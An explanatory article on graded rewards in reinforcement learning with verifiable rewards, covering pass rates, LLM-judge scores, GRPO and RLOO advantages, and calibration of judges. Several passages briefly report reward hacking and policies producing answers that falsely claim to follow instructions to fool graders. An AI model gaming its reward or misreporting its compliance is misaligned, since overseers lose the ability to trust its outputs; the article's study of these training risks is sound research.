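# Partial credit and LLM-judge scores as uncalibrated rewards in reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks

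## Why add a graded score to a pass/fail check?

Reinforcement learning scores a system's behaviour with a number, called the reward, and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. When developers train large language models this way, they often have to derive the reward from people's preferences between answers. For verifiable tasks, a short program can compute it instead. Examples include maths problems with known answers and programming exercises with unit tests, which run the submitted code on fixed inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

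Developers often want a reward finer than 1 or 0. A program that passes seven of its ten tests might earn 0.7. A solution that goes wrong on its last line might earn more than one that goes wrong on its first, or a second language model might read the answer and mark it. These are all graded scores, meaning rewards with values between fail and pass. They carry a risk that a pass/fail check does not, because the training algorithm uses the number even though it isn't obvious what the number measures. A program that passes 70% of its tests is not 70% likely to be correct, and it may be nowhere near 70% of the way to being fixed.

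### One step of training

The data for RLVR are prompts, each with a reference answer or a set of tests. The policy, which is the language model being trained, sees only the prompt and writes a group of several answers to it. The answers differ because the model picks each word at random, using probabilities it computes. The check gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm then changes the model's parameters slightly to make answers with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. The updated policy then answers the next batch of prompts.

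A run repeats the cycle some hundreds of times. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, made 768 updates, each on 64 programming problems with 16 answers per problem. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, made 100 updates on maths, each on 32 problems with 8 answers per problem. (They work at FuturixAI, and the judge they test is their own company's model.)

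A pass/fail check gives one reward for the whole solution. A solution with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward of 1 as a solution with no errors, and training makes every line of it more likely, including the errors.

The developer wants correctness, meaning a right answer reached properly or a program that behaves as it should on every valid input. A pass/fail check can err in both directions, because a test suite may omit the input on which a program breaks, and a rule that compares strings may reject a right answer written in an unexpected notation. The check is therefore a proxy reward, meaning a reward that training uses in place of correctness. A graded score, such as one from another model, is also a proxy, but its errors are different.

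### From rewards to advantages

The update does not use the raw reward. It uses the advantage, which is how far an answer's reward lies above or below the average of its group. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

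Take a group of eight answers of which one passes. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The pass gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. (The standard deviation is the population kind, which divides by eight and not by seven.)

A second algorithm, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), omits the division and compares each answer with the mean of the *other* answers in its group:

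$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Suppose one of eight attempts passes, and each attempt's reward is its score minus the mean score of the other seven. The pass gets +1 because the others all scored 0. Each failure gets −1/7, about −0.14, because the others include one pass and six failures.

| Passes in a group of 8 | GRPO: each pass | GRPO: each failure | RLOO: each pass | RLOO: each failure |
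|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

GRPO's division by $\sigma$ changes how much each prompt counts. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that with 0/1 rewards, and with each batch of answers used for a single update, RLOO and GRPO move the policy in the same direction, away from the average failing answer and towards the average passing one. If $p$ is the share of passes in the group, the size of the update is proportional to $p(1-p)$ for RLOO and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO. At one pass in eight, RLOO's update is 44% as large as at four in eight, and GRPO's is 66% as large. GRPO therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy rarely solves, but Thrampoulidis and colleagues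 point out that its update is no longer an unbiased estimate of the gradient of expected reward.

### Groups in which every answer fails

Both of those factors are zero when $p$ is zero. If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so RLOO gives each answer a value of zero. GRPO's formula gives zero divided by zero. Li and colleagues avoid this by adding a tiny constant to $\sigma$, while *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sets the values to zero directly. Either way, the policy learns nothing from the prompt, despite the compute used to generate eight answers. The policy also learns nothing when all eight answers pass, but in that case it has little left to learn from the prompt.

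On hard problems, every attempt in a group often fails. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts in a group of eight about 66% of the time, and all sixteen in a group of sixteen 44% of the time. If it solves the problem one time in a hundred, the figures are 92% and 85%. Doubling the group size doubles the compute needed for generation and helps only a little.

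Agnihotri and Kapoor counted how often this happens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 5,584 of the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. Before training, the model failed all eight attempts on 823 of these problems, about 15%, and got at most three of eight right on 1,758. Over the main runs, 57% of groups were entirely right or entirely wrong. In a run that used only the 1,758 hard problems and gave failed attempts some credit, 42 to 51% of groups contained no correct answer. These figures come from one small model and one dataset. A stronger policy on the same problems would leave fewer groups all wrong and more all right.

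A graded score can provide a training signal when every answer fails, because failed answers can receive different scores. Suppose that none of eight programs passes all ten tests, but seven of them pass two tests and one passes three. Under the pass/fail check, every advantage is zero. With the pass rate as the reward, seven programs score 0.2 and one scores 0.3, and GRPO gives the program with three passes an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. A fully correct program among seven failures would produce the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. RLOO keeps the scale and gives +0.10 and about −0.01. Whether either signal points towards a correct program depends on whether passing the extra test is related to correctness in general, which neither formula takes into account.

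A simpler alternative to adding a graded score is to leave out problems that are very easy or very hard for the model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it measured each problem's difficulty by how often an earlier version of the model solved it over repeated attempts. It kept only the moderately difficult problems for reinforcement learning, because the others give little signal. This works as long as moderately difficult problems are plentiful, but the policy is never trained on the problems it cannot yet solve, which are the ones where developers most want a graded score.

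### Answers that a rule cannot grade

Another reason to add a graded score is that pass/fail checks can misjudge answers. If the reference answer is "1/2", a rule that compares text will fail "0.5" unless its author thought of decimals. Mathematical software can recognize that the two are equal, but it is not much use when the reference answer is a paragraph.

Su and colleagues examined how many real exam questions have answers that a rule can verify, using 773,000 Chinese school maths questions from educational websites and 638,000 college-level questions across at least 48 subjects, from medicine to civil engineering. By their analysis, only 60.3% of the maths questions had a single-term numerical answer that a rule can verify, and the share fell to 45.4% for the multi-subject questions. The reference answers for their maths test questions averaged between 34 and 54 words, depending on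 the school level, compared with about one word in MATH and in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The percentages measure how many questions suit a rule, not how often a rule rejects a correct answer, which would also depend on how the rule extracts and compares answers. Still, the results suggest that the standard maths datasets make checking look easier than it is.

A language model that has the reference answer does better with such material. Su and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o grade the same answers against experts' references. The two models' agreement (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance) was above 0.86 in maths and above 0.88 in the other subjects. This is weaker evidence than agreement with a human examiner, because both models may make the same mistakes. Still, comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than judging its correctness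 without one.

Sometimes no check exists, or building and running one takes too many resources. Nobody has written unit tests for most programming requests, and a proof has no final number to match. For software tasks, Moonshot AI turned pull requests and issues from GitHub into environments with executable tests, which it ran on infrastructure that supports over 10,000 sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) at once. It also searched its pre-training data for human-written unit tests so that the rewards on synthetic problems would be correct. A judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers, needs neither tests nor sandboxes, but it does need computing power. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran theirs on a second graphics processor next to the one that trained the policy.

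Only the all-fail group is a reason to use a graded score specifically. Awkward notation and missing tests are reasons to use a judge, but a judge can return a plain pass or fail, and Su and colleagues trained policies with both pass/fail and graded verdicts.

### Pass rates, stages and marks

The simplest graded score is the pass rate. If a problem has $K$ tests, and $s_k(y)$ is 1 when program $y$ passes test $k$ and 0 when it does not, the pass rate is

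$$r(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y)$$

and the pass/fail reward is 1 when $r(y) = 1$ and 0 otherwise. The tests have to run in any case, so the pass rate comes at almost no extra cost. Li and colleagues list several recent projects that have trained on it. One of them is MiMo, a model from the electronics company Xiaomi, whose developers gave the harder tests more weight. The pass rate is a form of partial credit, a graded score that a rule computes for an answer that does not fully pass.

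A rule can also give partial credit on tasks that have no tests to count, but it may measure something far from correctness. Su and colleagues tried scoring free-form maths answers by their word overlap with the reference answer (Jaccard similarity). The untrained model averaged 43.4% on their maths test. Training with a strict rule, which checked whether the policy's answer contained the reference, raised this to 57.2%, while training with the overlap score lowered it slightly to 41.7%. Word overlap is a poor score even compared with other rule-based partial credit, because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one. The result therefore doesn't show whether pass rates make good rewards.

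Other scores give credit for the stages of a solution. Agnihotri and Kapoor split a solution into $n$ steps and have a judge say, with probabilities, which step contains the first error. Their progress score is the expected share of steps that come before it:

$$\text{prog} = q(\text{none}) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} q(k)\,\frac{k-1}{n}$$

Here $q(k)$ is the probability that the first error is in step $k$, and $q(\text{none})$ is the probability that there is no error. If the judge assigns probability 1 to a first error in step seven of a ten-step solution, progress is 0.6. In one version of the reward, an answer that matches the reference gets 1 and any other answer gets half its progress score, 0.3 in this example, so a failed attempt can never outscore a correct one. On failed attempts at the hard problems, the progress score averaged 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.19, which is enough spread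 to distinguish between attempts in a group where all of them fail. Even if the stages are objective, the credit depends on a model's judgment of where the first error lies.

Finally, a model can mark the answer as a whole. One way is to ask a judge model for a verdict of 1 or 0 and compute the reward from the probability it assigns to that verdict. In Su and colleagues' version, a verdict of 1 with probability 0.9 yields a reward of 0.9, and a verdict of 0 with probability 0.7 yields 0.3. This procedure doesn't ensure that the rewards are calibrated, which would mean that nine in ten of the answers marked 0.9 are correct. A reward model is instead a network that outputs a number directly, and developers usually train it on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that such numbers are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt.

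Whether the judge sees the reference answer matters at least as much as the form of its output. A judge that sees it can accept correct answers that the pass/fail check rejects because they use different notation. Otherwise, the judge has to work out whether the answer is right, on problems that may be too hard for it.

### What the laboratories do

Thrampoulidis and colleagues and Su and colleagues both cite Lambert and colleagues' 2024 report on Tülu 3, a family of open models, when they introduce RLVR. Early RLVR rewards were mostly binary and came from rules. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, kept to rules for reasoning tasks and avoided neural reward models because of their cost and because of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward through behaviour that does not achieve the intended goal.

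The leading Chinese laboratories have since brought model-written grades into training on a large scale, but their reports don't show that they have changed their minds about R1's choice. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a "generative reward model", a judge that evaluates answers against rubrics (written lists of criteria) and replaces the older kind of reward model, which outputs a single number. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles. But DeepSeek introduces this judge for tasks that are hard to verify, and writes that simple rules or test cases typically suffice for tasks that are easy to verify. This suggests that the company saw no need for a judge on easily verified tasks, though the remark is too general to show whether it ever used pass rates as rewards for maths or coding.

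Moonshot AI divides tasks in much the same way, with more detail. *Kimi K2* describes question-and-answer pairs and puzzles with verifiable rewards for maths, science and logic, and unit tests for code. It explains where the tests come from, but not whether a program that passes most of them earns part of the reward. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compares its own answers in pairs against rubrics. Moonshot AI also files some tasks under verifiable rewards although a model does some of the grading. Code checks whether answers comply with instructions that set a length, and a judge assesses compliance with instructions that need some interpretation. A further layer looks for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, so the company evidently expected the policy to produce answers that would fool its graders. A separate judge looks for factual claims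 that the context doesn't support.

The check also helps train K2's judge. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot AI keeps updating the judge on the policy's answers to verifiable prompts, where the check provides the correct verdict, hoping that this will also improve how it judges writing and conversation.

*Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, July 2026) presents a successor with 2.8 trillion parameters. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe its judge as an agent that writes a rubric and then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament of paired comparisons. They place it among the methods that extend reinforcement learning beyond tasks with an exact checker. The three reports are evidence of what large developers find workable, but they are poor evidence of whether a judge's score would do better or worse than a check on the same maths problem, because a company's training method reflects cost and convenience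 as well as results. Agnihotri and Kapoor found nothing in any of the reports on whether the judge's scores are calibrated, which bears directly on their use as rewards. They add that Moonshot AI lists the finer handling of calibrated uncertainty in K2 as future work.

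## What does it mean for a reward to be calibrated?

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability. It is calibrated if it also behaves like one, so that among all the answers with score $s$, a share $s$ are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are right, about 10% of those it scores 0.1 are right, and so on for other scores. One wrong answer with a score of 0.8 therefore doesn't show that the judge is miscalibrated, since about one in five answers with that score should be wrong.

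"Calibrated" also has another meaning. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), which tests the confidence of 20 language models, calls a model calibrated if its confidence is higher on the items it gets right than on the items it gets wrong. This property is ranking accuracy, and a score can have it without being calibrated in the sense used here, and vice versa.

### Three measures on ten answers

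Suppose a policy writes five answers to an easy prompt, four of them right, and five answers to a hard prompt, one of them right. Four hypothetical judges score the ten answers. The ordinary judge makes various mistakes. The constant judge gives every answer 0.5, which is the base rate, the share of all ten answers that are right. The squeezed judge gives right answers 0.95 and wrong answers 0.90. The prompt-average judge gives each answer the share of right answers on its prompt, which is 0.8 for the easy prompt and 0.2 for the hard one.

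| Prompt | Answer | How many | Ordinary | Constant | Squeezed | Prompt-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | right | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Easy | right | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Easy | wrong | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| Hard | right | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Hard | wrong | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| Hard | wrong | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.2 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score $\bar{s}_b$ with its share of correct answers $\bar{y}_b$. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers $n_b$ out of $n$:

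$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b \rvert$$

The ordinary judge gives three different scores, so each score gets its own bin. Three of the four answers scored 0.9 are right, a gap of 0.15. Two of the four scored 0.6 are right, a gap of 0.10. Neither of the two scored 0.2 is right, a gap of 0.20. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the ten answers gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14.

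The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.9 costs 0.01 and a wrong one at 0.9 costs 0.81. The ordinary judge's ten penalties add up to 1.96, for a Brier score of 0.196 (lower is better). If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the judge gives it $s$, the expected penalty is

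$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term $(s-p)^2$ is zero only when the score equals the true probability, and statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The term $p(1-p)$ is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so the Brier score is also lower for a judge that can tell right answers from wrong ones.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, define it by drawing one correct and one incorrect answer at random. The pair counts 1 if the correct answer has the higher score, 0 if it has the lower and one half if they tie, and AUROC is the average. The table contains 25 such pairs. The ordinary judge ranks 16 correctly, ties on 7 and ranks 2 incorrectly, so its AUROC is 19.5/25, or 0.78. A perfect ranking gives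 1 and random scores give 0.5 on average.

| Judge | ECE | Brier score | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, pairs from the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.196 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Squeezed | 0.475 | 0.406 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prompt-average | 0 | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A known weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If both of the squeezed judge's scores fall in one bin, the judge's ECE drops from 0.475 to 0.425, although no score has changed.

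### Calibration without ranking, and ranking without calibration

A judge that always returns the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but a policy trained on its scores would learn nothing because every advantage would be zero. Agnihotri and Kapoor report expected calibration error (ECE) but never use it to choose between two rewards, because such a judge has an ECE of 0.

The squeezed judge is badly calibrated, since it gives 0.90 to answers that are certainly wrong, but it scores every right answer above every wrong one. Its Brier score is worse than the constant judge's, so even a proper scoring rule can rank a judge that provides no training signal above one that does.

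The squeezed judge is easy to fix. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that applying a strictly increasing function to the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. One such function, which maps 0.90 to 0 and 0.95 to 1, would make this judge perfect. In practice, developers fit a simple curve to some labelled answers. Temperature scaling divides the score's log-odds by a constant, and Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. Neither method can help the constant judge, because it gives every answer the same score and so doesn't rank them.

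Whether a score must be calibrated or only put answers in the right order depends on how it is used. Gulati and Wunder study a reviewer who has time to check a fixed number of answers and picks the lowest-scored ones. They note that this requires only the right order. A rule that accepts every answer scored above 0.8 needs calibration. A reward is somewhere in between, because training compares answers with one another, but the size of the gaps between their scores can matter too. If every gap were squeezed to a twentieth of its size, GRPO's division by $\sigma$ would undo the change, while RLOO's advantages would shrink to a twentieth.

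### One prompt, many prompts and a changing policy

The prompt-average judge has an ECE of 0, the best Brier score of the four judges and an AUROC of 0.80, but it is as useless for training as the constant judge because it gives all five answers in a group the same score. Its AUROC is above 0.50 only because it scores answers to the easy prompt higher than answers to the hard one, and GRPO and RLOO don't compare answers across prompts. Only eight of the 25 pairs used to compute AUROC contain two answers to the same prompt. On those eight, the prompt-average judge's AUROC is 0.50, and the ordinary judge's falls from 0.78 to 0.56.

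Something similar happens with real judges. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's quality ratings across all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect choice would have achieved. This was partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs. These chat prompts have no correct answer, and Landesberg did not train on the scores, so the size of the drop in correlation within prompts may not carry over to maths or code. The cause of the drop does carry over, because prompts vary in difficulty there too.

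A judge can also be calibrated over all prompts together but miscalibrated on each one. The constant judge's score of 0.5 is right on average over all ten answers in the table, but it is 0.3 too low on the easy prompt and 0.3 too high on the hard one. Subtracting the group average removes this error because the error is the same for every answer to a prompt. It would still do harm if a developer used the raw scores to select prompts or to accept answers above a threshold.

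A judge's calibration also depends on the policy, which changes during training. Suppose a judge gives a score of 0.8 to 40% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. If half of the policy's answers are correct, then out of 100 answers, 20 correct and 5 incorrect ones get this score, so it is calibrated: 80% of the answers that receive it are correct. On harder problems, where only 20% of answers are correct, the same judge gives 0.8 to 8 correct and 8 incorrect answers, so only 50% of the answers with that score are correct. If training raises the policy's accuracy to 80%, that share rises to 94%, although the judge is no better or worse at telling right from wrong. Changes in the policy's style or the kinds of mistakes it makes will also shift the 40% and 10% rates. On-policy calibration, measured on the answers the policy is currently producing, can therefore differ from calibration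 on a benchmark. Agnihotri and Kapoor found on-policy miscalibration when they trained on hard problems, where the average score was 0.28 but only 17% of the answers were correct.

Afrin and Shihab describe calibration as depending on the distribution a judge is applied to, not on the judge alone. Their proof uses a judge that scores half of the answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75. In one domain, 25% of the answers scored 0.25 are correct, as are 75% of those scored 0.75. In another domain, these proportions are reversed. Both domains have the same distribution of scores and the same overall accuracy of 50%, but the calibration error is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Nobody could detect the miscalibration without labelled answers from the second domain.

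The differences between real domains are smaller but still matter. Agnihotri and Kapoor had their company's judge score 1,024 answers in each of five domains. Among the answers it scored above 0.9 before any correction, 87% were right in maths and 94% on general-knowledge questions, but only 74% in code. They explain that a model that reads a program without running it can't see the edge case that fails a hidden test. A correction fitted on maths answers lowered this judge's ECE in all four other domains. The same procedure raised the ECE of an ordinary language model of the same size in all four, in one of them from 0.20 to 0.30. A good calibration figure on a benchmark thus may not hold for other questions, answers from other models or scores obtained in a different way.

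### How sure judges are, and how often they are right

Researchers obtain a judge's confidence in three ways. They can ask for a number, which gives a stated confidence. They can ask for a verdict several times and count how often the judge gives the same one. Or they can look at the probabilities the model assigns to its next word. Gulati and Wunder use the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

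Token probabilities take little compute to obtain, but they are informative only if the judge decides its verdict at the token where they are read. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli tested this with judges that compare two answers. Three judges from the Qwen3 family began with something other than a verdict on 12 to 49% of pairs. Reading a verdict from the first token anyway mostly returned whichever answer came first in the prompt. Swapping the two answers reversed the result 90% of the time, against 48% when the judge could write its response first. Two other judges almost always began with the verdict. Letting a judge reason first creates another problem. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the judge has then already settled on a verdict in its reasoning, and the verdict token only repeats it. A probability of 0.99 at that token shows that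 the verdict follows from the reasoning, which may itself be wrong.

Some methods build a reward from a confidence that has no link to correctness. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) have models rate answers from 1 to 5, and they give more weight to a model whose probabilities concentrate on one rating. The weight is 1/(1 + variance), so a model that puts all its probability on 5 gets the maximum weight of 1 whether or not the answer deserves a 5.

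Most of the evidence indicates that LLM judges are overconfident. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. GPT-4o picked the correct answer 50% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.39. Estimating its confidence from repeated sampling or token probabilities gave higher ECEs of 0.47 and 0.45, respectively. The two most accurate judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were right on 77% of pairs and had an ECE of 0.12. The results may overstate the weakest models' overconfidence. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the scoring counted something besides simply choosing the wrong answer as an error.

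How overconfident a judge appears also depends on how hard the questions are. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured the stated confidence of six judges on JudgeBench and on the easier RewardBench. The ECE was between 0.11 and 0.26 on JudgeBench and between 0.01 and 0.08 on RewardBench. The judge with the highest ECE on JudgeBench (0.263) had the lowest on RewardBench (0.007). Radharapu and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on the easier set makes overconfidence look like good calibration. A judge that always claims to be 95% sure will look well calibrated on any set where it is right 95% of the time. Developers most want graded scores on hard problems, so the JudgeBench figures are more relevant.

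Both studies ask for confidence in a choice between two answers, but a reward usually needs a score for a single answer. Afrin and Shihab collected such scores from small open judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters on eight kinds of task, including maths and code. The average ECE was 0.39 and the average AUROC was 0.61. The Brier score averaged 0.41 for these judges, 0.30 for four newer ones with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving every answer 0.5 would have produced a Brier score of 0.25, which only Sonnet beat, and only slightly. The exact values are uncertain because each task had only 40 answers, all written by a very small model, and two of the eight tasks used word overlap as a proxy for correctness. But the gap between the small judges and 0.25 is too large for these limitations to explain easily.

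An overconfident judge gives some wrong answers a score near 1 and some right answers a score near 0. It isn't necessarily generous, since its average score may be too high, too low or about right.

Some judge scores are better calibrated. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a small model trained to compare answers with a reference. The model's raw probabilities were reasonably calibrated, and temperature scaling with a constant of 1.75 made them nearly perfect. A constant above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, so the raw scores were somewhat too extreme. The reference and the task-specific training probably both helped. Landesberg found that asking GPT-5 for the probability that one answer beats another gave a calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities.

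Studies of how models rate their own answers have found similar results, though answering a question is a different task from grading another's answer. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), five of 15 models had a worse Brier score on 200 multiple-choice questions than they would have had by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. But Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four question categories, so overconfidence is not inevitable. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest general models in the tests of judging, date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

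### Partial credit as a measure of progress

A test pass rate is not a calibrated probability that a program is correct. If the tests are right, a program that fails even one of them is wrong. So among programs with a pass rate of 0.9, 0% are correct, whereas calibration would require 90%. The share is also 0% at every other pass rate below 1. Even at a pass rate of 1, it may be less than 100%, because a wrong program can pass every test. For example, a program that fails on a tenth of all valid inputs will pass ten randomly chosen tests about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). The pass rate is still a real frequency, since it equals the chance that the program passes a test drawn at random from the suite.

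People who reward partial credit usually want the score to measure progress. We can call a score calibrated in this second sense if a higher score means that the answer is closer to full correctness, or that the policy is more likely to reach it. This only requires the scores to rank failed answers correctly. An answer scored 0.6 doesn't have to be twice as good as one scored 0.3, and neither number has to be a probability.

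Pass rates can also fail to meet this requirement. If nine of a problem's ten tests expect the output "no", a program that always prints "no" scores 0.9 even though it contains no part of a solution. A program with the right algorithm and an off-by-one error may score 0, even though changing one character would fix it.

An answer can also be close to correct even when the policy that wrote it is unlikely to reach a correct one. If a problem has large inputs that need a fast algorithm, a program that tries every possibility might pass the seven tests with small inputs and run out of time on the other three. Its outputs are correct, so in one way it is close, but no small edit will make it fast enough. A policy that learns to write more programs like it may get no nearer to the right algorithm. Training should therefore reward the likelihood of reaching a correct answer rather than closeness,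 because the policy writes new answers instead of repairing its failed ones.

That likelihood is harder to measure than a pass rate, but restarting the policy partway through a solution gives some idea of it. Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 failed maths solutions and had the policy finish each one four times from just before the step their judge flagged as the first error, and four times from just after it. The policy reached the right answer in 13.3% of attempts from before the step and 6.9% from after it. With a randomly chosen step, the figures were 9.1% and 9.7%. The judge was therefore finding steps that harm a solution, which a progress score needs. A more direct test would be to check whether the policy completes more of the failed solutions with high progress scores than of those with low ones, but they did not make this comparison.

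## How does a scoring error change what the model learns?

A score changes the policy only through the advantage, so the effect of a scoring error depends on the other scores in the group. An error shared by all the answers cancels out, but an error of a few hundredths on a single answer can give it as large an advantage as a correct solution would get.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a judge gives each answer to a prompt the score $a r_i + b$ instead of the score $r_i$ it should have, where $a$ is positive. The group's mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and its standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so GRPO computes

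$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

which is the same advantage as before. A judge that is 0.2 too generous to every answer, or that squeezes its scores into half their proper range, therefore does no harm. The values of $a$ and $b$ can even differ from prompt to prompt, because GRPO normalizes each group separately. (The tiny constant that implementations add to $\sigma$ spoils this only when the scores are almost identical.) RLOO cancels $b$ but not $a$, so halving the range of the scores also halves the update.

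Real miscalibration is seldom this regular. An overconfident judge pushes its scores towards both ends of the scale, which moves some scores more than others. This can change the sign of an answer's advantage without changing the ranking. If a judge gives two wrong answers 0.1 and 0.4 and the right one 0.9, the mean is 0.47 and training makes both wrong answers less likely. If the judge gives 0.7 instead of 0.4, the mean is 0.57 and training makes that wrong answer more likely. The AUROC is 1 in both cases, so a perfect ranking does not guarantee that every wrong answer gets a negative advantage.

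According to *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), dividing by the standard deviation in a group of two answers keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The higher-scored answer gets +1 and the other −1, however close their scores are.

### Groups with no right answer

Ignoring the size of the gap between two scores is harmless when one answer is right and the other wrong, but not when both are wrong. The same problem occurs in larger groups. Suppose a judge gives seven wrong answers 0.30 and an eighth wrong answer 0.34. The mean is 0.305 and the standard deviation 0.0132, so the eighth answer's advantage is 0.035 / 0.0132, or +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer gets in a group of eight under a pass/fail check.

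| Group of 8 | Standard deviation | Highest answer: GRPO | Highest answer: mean subtracted, no division | Highest answer: RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer at 1, seven wrong at 0 | 0.331 | +2.65 | +0.875 | +1.00 |
| One wrong answer at 0.34, seven wrong at 0.30 | 0.013 | +2.65 | +0.035 | +0.04 |

Without the division, the wrong answer's advantage is 1/25 of the right answer's. With the division, the size of the gap between 0.30 and 0.34 makes no difference, because an answer that scores above $N-1$ tied answers always gets an advantage of $\sqrt{N-1}$. More generally, the squared advantages add up to $N$ in every group whose scores differ. By this measure, GRPO gives a group of wrong answers with nearly equal scores as much total weight as a group with four right and four wrong answers.

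Pass/fail rewards limit this amplification. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division weights a prompt with success rate $p$ by an extra factor of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. But in a group of eight, the smallest nonzero standard deviation of pass/fail rewards is 0.331, so the division multiplies an answer's lead by about 3 at most. Graded scores have no such minimum, and in the example the division multiplies the wrong answer's lead by 76.

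Whether this amplification does damage depends on what causes the gap of 0.04. If the gap is due to chance, it will favour different kinds of answers on different prompts, and its effects on the model will partly cancel out. If the judge consistently prefers longer answers, the effects will add up. If the answer scored 0.34 is closer to a solution, the amplification is what the developer wants. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run on hard problems, where nearly half of the groups had no correct answer, a large part of the training signal came from such gaps. Li and colleagues suspect that the division also explains why pass rates sped up early training under GRPO but hardly did under RLOO, though they did not test this.

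One remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes this in Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant that also drops a division by answer length. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that Dr. GRPO's advantages are the same as RLOO's apart from a constant factor of $N/(N-1)$. In a comparison on MATH problems, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter, probably because it treats length differently, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

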